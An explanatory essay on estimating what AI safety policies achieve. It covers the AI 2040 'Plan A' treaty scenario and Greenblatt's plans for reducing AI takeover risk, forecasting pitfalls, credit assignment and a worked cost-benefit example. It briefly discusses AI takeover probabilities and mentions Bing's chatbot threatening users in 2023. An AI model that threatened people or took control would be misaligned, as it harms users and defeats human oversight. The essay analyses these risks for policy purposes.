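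Lifland is confident only that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D, not in the exact figures. The outcome also seems to depend on more than time. By these figures, Plan C takes only about five weeks longer than Plan D but has a 15-percentage-point higher chance of avoiding a takeover, presumably because the leading company puts more effort into safety.

It is tempting to read the effect of Plan A off the table as 72 − 25 = 47 points. But Plan D is only the most likely alternative, so it isn't the whole unmanaged baseline. Weighting Plans B, C+, C and D by the midpoints of the authors' odds gives a baseline of about 35 percent:

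$$\frac{11.5 \times 50 + 16.5 \times 45 + 15 \times 40 + 37.5 \times 25}{11.5+16.5+15+37.5} \approx 35$$

Plan A then adds about 37 points instead of 47.

As with the ozone layer, most of the authors' disagreement about what a treaty would add comes from disagreement about what would happen without one. Their estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover range from 70 to 81 percent under Plan A, but from 10 percent (Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project) to 55 percent (Ryan Greenblatt) under Plan D. Choosing Plan A over Plan D therefore raises the chance by at least 60 percentage points by Kokotajlo's estimates and by at most 26 by Greenblatt's.

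### What the authors assume

The writer Scott Alexander, who drafted parts of the scenario, explains its ground rules in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The scenario assumes that America makes good choices, but all other countries have to behave believably, which includes trying to thwart America when that serves their interests.

In the story, China agrees to the deal because it shares American fears about AI and, since it is losing the race, would benefit from an enforced tie. This is fairly plausible. American behaviour is harder to believe, because by 2028 the country's leaders have apparently come to see AI much as AI safety researchers do. One reader of the announcement complained that these political assumptions are left unstated, and asked why a government that thought AI so dangerous would leave it with private companies at all.

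The agreement also has to last. Alexander thinks the biggest risk of moving too slowly is that the deal falls apart, and points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years. Arms control treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades, though Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. Plan A needs more than ten years of cooperation, during which, in the scenario, most people lose their jobs and the economy grows by about 50 percent in a single year. James Pethokoukis, an economic commentator whom Hamamoto cites, doubts that such fast growth is realistic. If he is right, the promised payments to citizens would be much smaller, and voters would have less reason to support the plan.

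Another assumption is that dangerous AI will keep needing a lot of computing power. Alexander reports that the authors expect governments to find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Better algorithms could shorten that time. At the rate assumed earlier for California's threshold, the computing power needed for a given ability would fall about a thousandfold in ten years. A country that hid 1 percent of the world's computing power when the deal began in 2029 could use it in 2039 to do what would have taken ten times the world's entire supply in 2029.

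For this reason, Plan A aims to slow algorithmic progress in particular. But it also calls for developers to publish nearly all their research, which anybody running a secret project could read. In the discussion beneath the AI Futures Project's announcement on the forum LessWrong, one critic argued for restricting publication instead, because researchers have advanced the field mostly by sharing their ideas. Someone else replied that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing. A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, similarly thought that sudden breakthroughs with little computing power have been rare. This is somewhat reassuring, but the plan depends on them staying rare for a decade in which AIs as good as the best human researchers are looking for them.

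### A recommended scenario is not a forecast

The AI Futures Project describes Plan A as "a recommendation, not a prediction". The group's earlier scenario, AI 2027, was meant as a prediction, and Kokotajlo called it a "scenario forecast" on a Lawfare podcast. AI 2040 recommends that governments adopt the plan and predicts what would follow if they did.

They don't expect governments to adopt it. Their odds for Plan A are 3 to 15 percent, or 5 to 20 percent for Plan A "or something like it", according to a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). A long scenario can easily feel more likely than that, because each step follows sensibly from the one before. But if a story has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the last, the chance of the whole story is

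$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

Adding detail makes a story more convincing and less probable at the same time.

The ten-year delay is also an assumption rather than an estimate. When work on the scenario began, Larsen gave even odds that developers would fully automate AI research by roughly 2030. The project director, Kokotajlo, now has a median estimate of the end of 2028. In the scenario, the two governments make their deal in 2029, so by his estimate there is about an even chance that they would be too late.

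Writing a plan out in detail is still useful, because it can be hard to see where a vague proposal fails. Several of the objections above are about particular steps, and nobody could have raised them against a general call for international cooperation. But a policymaker who wants to know what an AI treaty would achieve should also consider one that governments negotiate badly and enforce unevenly. Plan A is closer to the optimum than to an actual outcome, in terms of the score that Hovi and colleagues proposed for environmental treaties.

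### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt, the chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had already tried to quantify the value of political will. In October 2025 he described five plans that differ in how much governments and companies are prepared to do. Their letter labels resemble those in AI 2040, but the definitions differ.

Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes five scenarios. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, a small team inside a company gets limited computing power to reduce the risk, and in Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. According to an AI-generated abstract, Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent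 under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E.

These are one person's judgements. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt came second among 413 entries in a contest to forecast AI progress in 2025. But forecasting a year of progress is a different task from forecasting whether ten years of safety work would prevent a takeover, for which nobody has a track record.

The figures also depend heavily on what "Plan A" means. In AI 2040, no author gives more than an 81 percent chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan A, so Greenblatt's estimate of the risk under a plan of that name has risen from 7 percent to at least 19 percent. The later figure probably covers governments that attempt the plan and carry it out badly, while the earlier one applies to a world that already has the political will and the ten years, though he may also have become more pessimistic.

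Greenblatt thought most effort should go into improving Plans C and D, which depend on the staff and leaders of AI companies, rather than into Plan A. The best plan may be a poor one to work on if one more person would add very little to it.

### Asking forecasters about policies

Asking several people makes a forecast depend less on any one of them. In 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop with about 20 AI specialists and experienced forecasters. The participants discussed four possible worlds in 2030, which differed in how fast AI developed and how far countries and companies cooperated. They then identified the developments that would lead to each world and forecast how government policies and agreements between companies might affect those developments.

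One pair of forecasts concerned policies on computing hardware. Participants put the chance that more than ten companies or governments would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 at 51 percent in one case and 68 percent in the other. The lower figure presumably assumes the policies are in place. A developer counted as being at the forefront if it had trained a model with at least a tenth of the computing power used for the first "transformative" AI.

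Only five or six people on average answered each question, and Metaculus warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience". With so few answers, one person can move the median a long way. Suppose five people answer 30, 40, 51, 68 and 75 percent, so that the median is 51. If the person at 40 moves to 80, the median rises to 68, a change as large as the whole apparent effect of the policies.

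The participants also wrote a story in which the world agrees to pause AI development. In it, OpenAI releases GPT-5 in the middle of 2025, close to the actual release in August. But the story keeps China at least five years behind the United States, and by 2026 the real gap was closer to six months. Although the story was an illustration rather than a forecast, this error matters because the size of the American lead largely determines what China would accept in a deal.

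The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* chooses its questions more systematically. Between 2022 and 2023, the institute's researchers interviewed three *superforecasters* (people with unusually good forecasting records) and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. They asked each one which events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and wrote 75 questions from the answers. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how their estimate of the chance of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen.

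The researchers ranked the questions by *value of information*, which depends on how far a forecaster expects the answer to move their estimate. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 10 percent, and an event with even odds would move that estimate to 15 percent if it happened and 5 percent if it didn't. The expected movement is 5 points. An event that would raise the estimate to 60 percent, but has only a 1 percent chance of happening, has an expected movement of about 1 point.

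Questions from the interviews were much more informative than the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, they were nine times as informative on average. Nine of the 13 interview questions compared were more informative than all ten popular ones. The test was small, with eight superforecasters, but the difference for questions resolving by 2030 was statistically significant.

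A question about restrictions on computing power, the kind of policy Plan A depends on, was among the least informative in the published ranking. It scored 0.13 percent of the maximum possible value, while a question about AI causing large-scale deaths, met by an ineffectual response, scored 6.34 percent. A conditional forecast can hide the effect of a policy, so the low score does not necessarily mean the forecasters thought such restrictions would achieve little.

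### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal estimate

In the same study, the experts' average estimate of the chance of extinction was 17 percent, and they thought extinction more than twice as likely if, by 2030, AI systems had done something like freeze the assets of at least 1 percent of a country's population for over a year. This surprised Will Aldred, who had written the report on the Metaculus workshop. He agreed that such an event would suggest that AI was more dangerous than people thought, but it could also frighten governments into acting and so reduce the risk.

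The experts and Aldred could both be right. The experts estimated how dangerous the world would look after a warning, not whether the warning makes it more dangerous.

The same confusion can make a good policy look harmful. In an invented example, a serious AI accident has a 50 percent chance of happening. Without a new safety policy, the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if the accident happens and 5 percent if it doesn't. Governments adopt the policy 80 percent of the time after an accident and 20 percent of the time otherwise. The policy cuts the risk by a quarter in either case, to 15 percent with an accident and 3.75 percent without one.

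Now ask a perfectly informed forecaster for the risk given that governments adopt the policy. If they adopt it, there is an 80 percent chance that an accident has happened. If they don't, the chance is only 20 percent. The correct answers are

$$\text{policy: } 0.8 \times 15 + 0.2 \times 3.75 = 12.75 \qquad \text{no policy: } 0.2 \times 20 + 0.8 \times 5 = 8$$

So the risk is 12.75 percent with the policy and 8 percent without it, even though the policy reduces it in every situation. Neither forecast is wrong, but anyone who subtracts one from the other will conclude that a helpful policy adds nearly 5 points of risk. This is the same kind of selection effect as with speed cameras, but across possible futures instead of towns.

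More forecasters or better ones wouldn't remove the error, because the forecaster in the example already knows everything. If the policy were stronger and halved the risk, the two forecasts would be 8.5 and 8 percent, and its adoption would get a very low value-of-information score. This could explain the low score for restrictions on computing power, though the score could equally mean that the forecasters thought the restrictions unlikely or useless.

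The error can also make a policy look better than it is. Greenblatt's 68-point gap between Plans A and E is the difference between a world with great political will and one with almost none. If political will is strongest where people have already seen how dangerous AI is, as it may be, the gap understates what the safety work achieves. But countries able to cooperate for ten years might also have avoided many of the dangers without a formal plan, in which case the gap overstates what the work achieves. Lifland's table comes closer to a causal comparison because every plan starts in early 2029. Even so, an American government would probably attempt Plan A only if something had frightened it into doing so.

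### Asking a better question

The simplest remedy is to ask about the accident separately. A forecaster then gives the risk with and without the policy if an accident happens, and again if it doesn't. Each pair shows the true reduction of a quarter. To get an overall effect, weight both pairs by the 50 percent chance of an accident:

$$\text{policy: } 0.5 \times 15 + 0.5 \times 3.75 \approx 9.4 \qquad \text{no policy: } 0.5 \times 20 + 0.5 \times 5 = 12.5$$

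In the corrected calculation, the policy reduces the risk by about 3 points. The earlier calculation was wrong because it weighted accidents at 80 percent on one side and 20 percent on the other.

This works only if the person writing the questions has thought of every important influence on both the policy and the risk. An election, a breakthrough or a crisis with China could matter as much as an accident. It also fails if the policy changes the chance of an accident. Because the forecaster compares worlds with an accident only to other worlds with an accident, the estimate would leave out the benefit of a law that prevents accidents.

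Asking forecasters just before the vote can also help. A forecast made in 2026 about a policy in 2029 reflects three years of events, such as an accident, that might lead to the policy. Just before the vote, forecasters already know about any accident, so they learn much less from the result. They still learn something if the legislators have seen secret evidence.

A question can also compare the risk if a bill passes by one vote with the risk if it fails by one vote. Legislatures that split almost evenly have probably seen similar evidence, so the two cases should differ mainly in the policy. However, the answer applies only to close votes, and most such questions would never resolve.

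Finally, the question can specify that chance, such as a coin toss, decides whether the policy takes effect. Forecasters then estimate the causal effect directly, but nobody can score their answers unless somebody actually tosses the coin. Governments could come close by randomly assigning companies to the staggered compliance dates suggested earlier. Forecasters could then predict the difference between the early and late groups in, say, how many dangerous flaws they report, and find out within a year or two whether they were right.

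### Are such probabilities fit for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who made the case for treating AI as a normal technology, think governments shouldn't use these probabilities at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but human extinction by AI has no reference class. The second is to use theory, as astronomers do when they combine physics with records of small impacts to estimate the chance of a large asteroid strike, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

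Those feelings vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The top quarter of the experts gave 12 percent or more, while the bottom quarter of the superforecasters gave almost zero. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with money at stake, and few changed their minds.

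Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the probabilities are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or take up forecasting. Another reason is that a common scoring rule penalizes forecasters without limit for giving zero probability to something that then happens, but barely penalizes them for saying 1 percent when the true probability is one in a million.

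They illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters. Both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1 percent. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. It would take about a hundred million questions to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster would score better.

The setup makes the task harder than necessary. If both forecasters answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about a hundred thousand questions would be enough. If every question also concerned an event with a true probability below 1 percent, it would take somewhat over a thousand. That would be laborious but possible, so researchers could find out who overestimates the probability of ordinary rare events, such as dam failures. They still couldn't tell whether the same people overestimate the danger from AI.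 The argument is also about very small probabilities, so it is weaker against estimates like Greenblatt's, where the dispute is between 7 and 75 percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main concern is legitimacy. They argue that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject, and give the example of restricting the release of open models. This is persuasive for costly restrictions but less so for cheap ones. Suppose a reporting law costs $50 million and removes 1 percent of the risk of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage. It pays for itself if the risk is above

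$$\frac{50 \text{ million}}{0.01 \times 10 \text{ trillion}} = 0.05\%$$

If we use the tournament's figures for this risk, both medians are well above the threshold, so the typical expert and the typical superforecaster should both support the law even though their estimates differ by a factor of eight. If the law cost $10 billion, the threshold would be 10 percent, and only the most worried experts would think it worth the money. So the disagreement matters a lot when a measure is expensive, but it may not change the decision when a measure is cheap.

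A government that refuses to use probabilities and decides against the law is still acting as though the risk, or the law's effect on it, were small. But the calculation also depends on the 1 percent, the law's counterfactual effect, and the evidence for that is no better than the evidence for the risk. Some errors, however, cancel in a comparison. A forecaster who doubles every risk will say that a policy cuts a risk from 40 to 20 percent when it actually cuts it from 20 to 10. The forecaster overstates the reduction in percentage points but is right that the policy halves the risk.

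Forecasters could earn more trust by predicting the effects of policies whose results are already known or soon will be. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) is a test of this kind for AI systems that simulate how companies, agencies and others respond to a policy. The paper cites a review of 35 studies that used AI agents to simulate social behaviour, 15 of which checked only whether the results looked plausible. The test uses 679 cases that people checked against public records. The AI systems learn from policies before 2024, then predict whether later ones pass, whom they affect, and whether each affected group gains or loses. A model trained directly on the records was best at predicting who gains and loses, and simulating each group as a separate agent didn't improve on it.

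Checking against the record is a better test than plausibility, but it can't separate what a policy caused from what would have happened anyway. The Construction Physics scores for federal laws have the same limitation.

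## Combining the evidence into an estimate

No single method can measure what an AI rule would achieve, but different kinds of evidence can inform different parts of an estimate. The record of older regulations gives some idea of how many firms would comply. Tests of AI models show how often testing finds a flaw, and forecasters can at least guess at the chance of a disaster that has never happened. An analyst can combine these in six steps:

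1. Name the outcome and a date.
2. Fix the unmanaged baseline.
3. Break the rule's effect into parts.
4. Give each part a range.
5. Subtract the rule's costs and any backfire.
6. Test which part moves the answer most.

### A worked example

The inputs in this example are illustrative. A legislature is considering a law that would, from January 2027, require large developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities and fix what they find.

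The outcome is a disaster caused by AI that does at least $1 trillion of damage before the end of 2036. With a vaguer outcome, such as "AI goes badly", two people could agree on a probability while picturing different events. The date matters too, because a 10 percent risk over ten years is only about 1 percent a year.

The baseline, or the chance of that disaster if the bill fails, is 10 percent.

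The law's effect then has three parts. Coverage is the share of the baseline risk that comes from developers and models within the law's reach, here 60 percent. The rest comes from foreign developers, models below the law's threshold and copies already in circulation. Compliance is the share of the covered risk that comes from developers who change what they do because of the law, here 70 percent. Effectiveness is how much of the risk from those developers the testing removes, here 40 percent. The risk falls by

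$$10\% \times 0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.4 = 1.68 \text{ percentage points}$$

The law might also increase risk, for example by driving some development to countries without one. If that adds 0.5 percentage points, the net reduction is 1.18 points, and the chance of disaster falls from 10 percent to 8.82 percent.

An easy mistake with compliance is to count developers who would have tested anyway. If they make up half of the 70 percent, the gross effect is 0.84 points but the net effect is only 0.34.

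Coglianese's figures for environmental rules imply compliance of 40 to 65 percent, though a regulator can watch a few large developers more closely than thousands of factories. The 48 percent estimate for effectiveness comes from invented figures in the earlier testing example, and nobody has good data to replace them. The ranges for these inputs should therefore be wide.

| | Low | Central | High |
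|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Coverage | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Compliance | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| Effectiveness | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Reduction in risk, in points | 0.09 | 1.68 | 5.67 |
| Added risk from backfire, in points | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Net effect, in points | −0.41 | +1.18 | +5.67 |

So the law could more than halve the risk or raise it slightly. Both extremes are unlikely, because they require every input to be low or every input to be high. Suppose each input has a 25 percent chance of taking its low value, a 50 percent chance of its central value, and a 25 percent chance of its high value, while the backfire stays at 0.5 points. If the inputs are independent, the average net effect is 1.06 points, and the law has about a 20 percent chance of raising the risk.

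The inputs probably aren't independent. A stricter law might remove more risk at each developer that complies, but fewer developers might comply, which would make the high column even less likely. On the other hand, all three inputs might rise or fall with the regulator's competence.

The law's counterfactual value is its benefit minus its costs. Reducing the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 1.18 percentage points is worth $11.8 billion. If testing, inspection and delayed products cost $5 billion over the decade, the law's counterfactual value is $6.8 billion. If they cost $15 billion, the law isn't worth passing in the central case, even though it reduces the risk of disaster.

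### Which input matters most

You can test an input by changing it while holding the others at their central values. The last column below shows the value at which the law stops reducing risk.

| Input | Values tried | Net effect, in points | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | 3% to 20% | 0.00 to 2.86 | 3.0% |
| Effectiveness | 10% to 70% | −0.08 to 2.44 | 11.9% |
| Coverage | 30% to 90% | 0.34 to 2.02 | 17.9% |
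| Compliance | 30% to 90% | 0.22 to 1.66 | 20.8% |
| Backfire | 0 to 1 point | 1.68 to 0.68 | 1.68 points |

Baseline risk affects the estimate more than any other input, and people disagree about it a lot. The low value of 3 percent is roughly the median expert forecast in the 2022 forecasting tournament, but that forecast was for extinction by 2100, a different outcome with a later date. Whether the law lowers or raises risk depends on the baseline only because the table fixes the backfire at 0.5 percentage points. If the backfire is instead proportional to the baseline risk, the law removes 11.8 percent of that risk at any baseline.

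Of the law's features, effectiveness affects the estimate most, and it is the only one that can make the estimate negative when it is low. Research money would therefore do more good if it were spent on finding out whether tests catch dangerous flaws than on another survey of how many developers test.

Changing one input at a time can miss the effect of changing several together. Low compliance alone leaves a net benefit of 0.22 points, but low compliance combined with low effectiveness gives a net harm of 0.32 points.

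### What one campaign adds

Suppose an advocacy group raises the law's chance of passing by 2 percentage points. In the central case its marginal contribution is

$$0.02 \times 1.18 \approx 0.024 \text{ points}$$

or about one chance in 4,200 of preventing the disaster. In money, it is 2 percent of $6.8 billion, or $136 million. Even an expensive campaign looks like a bargain at that price, which is a good reason to distrust the 2 points. Nobody can observe how much a campaign changed a bill's chances, and the people with the most detailed knowledge are usually the campaigners. If the true figure is 0.1 points, the campaign is worth $6.8 million. If the law is as bad as in the low column, the campaign does harm by succeeding.

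The same effect can also be counted more than once when several groups each calculate their own contribution. Suppose a legislator sponsored the law, a campaign group built support for it and a large developer endorsed it, and the law would have failed if any one of them had not acted. Each can truthfully claim the full 1.18 points, so their claims add up to 3.54 points, three times what the law achieved.

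The opposite can also happen. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. Each would have invented it without the other, so the counterfactual effect of each is zero, even though both did invent it.

The *Shapley value*, an idea from cooperative game theory, divides credit so that the shares always add up to the total. List every order in which the actors could have joined the effort, record what each actor adds at the moment of joining, and take the average:

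$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(P_i^R \cup \{i\}\big) - v\big(P_i^R\big)\Big]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the credit due to actor $i$, $R$ runs through the $n!$ possible orders, $P_i^R$ is the set of actors who join before $i$ in order $R$, and $v$ is what a given set of actors would achieve on its own. When all three actors are necessary, each gets a third of the credit, or 0.39 points.

Suppose instead that the law can pass only with the support of its sponsor and at least one of two campaign groups. The sponsor's counterfactual effect is 1.18 points, and each group's is zero because the other group would have been enough. The sponsor completes the winning combination in four of the six possible orders and each group in one, so the Shapley values are 0.79 for the sponsor and 0.20 for each group.

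The method also assigns blame. In another of Sempere's examples, ten people each release a copy of a harmful AI model, and the first release does all the damage. Each person can say that their own release made no difference, but the Shapley value gives each a tenth of the harm. The example also shows why a rule that would prevent all the harm if it bound all ten developers may prevent none of it if it binds only one.

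One weakness is that the shares depend on who counts as a separate actor. Sempere imagines a charity whose reminders lead 500,000 more people in an Indian state to get vaccinated. The charity gets credit for 250,000 of them if the government counts as one actor, but only about 45,000 if the government counts as ten separate agencies. The shares also become impractical to calculate exactly as the number of actors grows, since 20 actors can form about a million combinations.

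Sempere goes further and recommends using the Shapley value to decide what to do. Suppose twenty people can either work on a joint project worth 100 that needs all of them, or each do a separate project worth 10. If each person maximizes counterfactual effect, all of them choose the joint project, because each can claim the whole 100. Separate projects would have produced 200 in total. Each person's Shapley value is 5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so people who maximize Shapley value choose the separate projects.

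That is good advice for people who are still planning together. But if nineteen of them have irrevocably committed to the joint project, the twentieth adds 100 by joining and 10 by staying out. Someone following the Shapley value would still stay out, wasting everyone else's work. A foundation choosing its next grant should therefore estimate what the grant would change given what others are likely to do. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing credit afterwards and spotting annual reports whose claims add up to more than the total.

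### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

The economist Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to a whole country in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones reasons that if the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5 percent of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is.

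The model assumes that spending reduces the risk of extinction like this:

$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha x}$$

Here $x$ is spending and $\delta_0$ is the risk without any spending, which Jones sets at 1 percent. The share of the risk that spending can remove is $\varphi$, set at one half, and $\alpha$ measures how quickly spending removes that share. Jones chooses $\alpha$ by assuming that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. This calculation ignores the welfare of future generations.

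The assumption about effectiveness doesn't come from data on AI safety spending, and the answer depends heavily on it. If a year's GDP would remove only 20 percent of the removable risk, the best share falls to 7.2 percent, and at 10 percent it falls to zero. It also falls, to 12.5 percent, if a year's GDP would remove 80 percent, because less spending is then needed.

Jones accounts for the uncertainty by running the model 10 million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges. Optimal spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP, but it is zero in 33.1 percent of the runs, mostly where the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports Jones's conclusion that the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

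A simple check suggests that these shares are too high even if the assumption about effectiveness is right. Under the baseline inputs, spending $310 billion removes about 0.7 percent of the removable half percentage point of risk, or 0.0035 percentage points. Among 340 million Americans, that saves about 12,000 lives in expectation, worth roughly $120 billion at $10 million each. The spending therefore costs more than twice the value of the lives it saves, even though this first slice of spending is the most effective in the model.

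The explanation appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures spending as a share of ten years' GDP but measures the value of life in single years of consumption, so it counts ten years of sacrifice as though they were one. In Jones's test, a quantity must exceed 1 for any spending to be worthwhile. It is 3 in the baseline, but about 0.3 once spending and the value of life are both measured in ten-year units. Counting lives abroad or future generations could raise the benefit enough to bring it back above 1.

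Low-cost measures pass this check much more easily. By the same arithmetic, removing the whole half-point of risk is worth about $17 trillion to Americans alone. A regulator that costs $100 million a year would pay for itself by removing 0.0006 percent of the removable risk each year, while a programme costing 1 percent of GDP would have to remove 1.8 percent of it. Jones's case for spending more than the very small sums governments spend now is therefore stronger than the case for spending any particular share of GDP.

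In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) accepts that society should invest significantly in AI safety but doubts that governments will. She looks at US spending on protection from asteroids. By her rough estimate, $3 billion cut the chance that an asteroid would wipe out the American population within ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the figure Jones uses after allowing for the years before the danger arrives. One possible reason is that other countries benefit without paying, which would also apply to AI safety. She adds that engineers understand how to deflect an asteroid far better than anyone understands how to make AI safe. Her comparison is evidence of how much governments are willing to spend, but it is weak evidence of how much they should spend.

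### Should governments wait for better evidence?

When nobody knows how effective a rule would be, a legislature could act now or wait for better evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this choice the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm.

Many opponents of early regulation want proof of the danger first. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he called for rules based on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should keep to existing regulation until they understand AI's *marginal risk*, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), by seventeen researchers, argues that "highly committal"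 policy should meet a high standard of evidence, because major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good.

The best-known reply, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), argues that the existing evidence is biased towards finding little danger. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others. And a good record can mislead, as it did with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had flown nine times before the launch that destroyed it.

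They also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation, and that five of the seventeen researchers had undisclosed ties to industry. That is a reason to read the 2024 statement carefully, but it doesn't show the statement is wrong.

Casper and colleagues base their main argument on the difference between *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and *process* regulation, which governs how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring a nutrition label is process. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to delay substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, since registration, risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including whistleblower protections and a power for courts to compare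 a developer's safety documents with those of its peers.

This is persuasive for rules that are easy to comply with and produce reliable information, but process rules don't always meet either condition. Environmental impact statements can delay American projects for years. New York City's hiring law produced few published audits, and the audits with the worst results probably weren't published. Casper and colleagues defend their list as a light burden because the major developers have already committed to some of the most demanding items. But that means the rules add little at those companies unless they would otherwise have dropped the commitments.

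The two sides have since moved closer together. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), who include most of the seventeen, write in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also recommends mechanisms that generate evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarizes points of agreement among AI researchers, calls for governments to set up reporting by leading developers.

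Experts still disagree about costly substantive rules. The legal scholar John McGinnis, quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), would postpone any regulation aimed at existential threats until regulators know more. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but considers waiting for conclusive evidence unworkable when the possible harm is severe.

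The worked example can show when it is better to wait. Suppose the testing law is equally likely to be 70 percent effective, for a net benefit of 2.44 points, or 10 percent effective, for a net harm. The legislature will learn which is true after three years, and the risk is spread evenly over the ten years. The table gives the average net benefit in points for a mild failure, with the usual backfire of 0.5 points, and for a bad failure, with a backfire of 2 points.

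| Choice | Mild failure (−0.08) | Bad failure (−1.58) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the law now and keep it | 1.18 | 0.43 |
| Wait three years, then pass it only if it would work | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Pass it now and repeal it after three years if it fails | 1.21 | 0.98 |

Waiting is better than passing a permanent law only when failure would be bad. A law that the legislature can and will repeal is better than waiting in either case. An expiry date is therefore valuable, because legislators rarely repeal laws that are merely disappointing.

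The middle row also assumes that the legislature gets new evidence while it waits. If nobody collects any, the legislature faces the same choice three years later with seven-tenths of the benefit left. Opponents of early regulation who want better evidence therefore have a strong reason to support at least the reporting rules that would supply it.

### Checking someone else's estimate

Published assessments of AI policy often measure something other than its effect. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) score AI policies on how strongly they emphasise goals such as safety, national security and competition. They warn that the scores don't measure effectiveness, so a high safety score shouldn't be taken as evidence that a bill would make AI safer. They also say that every such framework contains value judgements that its users should be able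 to see.

The questions below apply to any estimate of what a rule achieves.

| Question | Usual sign of error |
|---|---|
| What outcome, and by what date? | A probability of "AI risk" with no event or deadline |
| Compared with what? | A baseline in which harm keeps growing and nobody reacts |
| Who changed their behaviour because of the rule? | Credit for everyone who complies |
| How does the change in behaviour reduce the final harm? | Counts of laws, audits or published policies |
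| Where does the effectiveness figure come from? | A precise result that rests on a round, assumed number |
| Do costs and benefits cover the same people and years? | Annual costs set against a decade of benefits |
| Could the answer be negative? | A range that starts at zero, with no allowance for backfire |
| Do the inputs vary together? | A best case that combines the strictest rule with the fullest compliance |
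| Who else claims the same effect? | Claims that add up to more than the total |
| Would the estimator have published the opposite result? | A campaigner or company that assesses its own work |

If there is time for only one check, the most useful is how far the least certain input would have to move to reverse the recommendation. The testing law would stop reducing risk only if effectiveness fell from 40 percent to below 12 percent. Someone who thinks AI tests are nearly worthless could reasonably oppose the law, and better evidence about the tests could change their mind.
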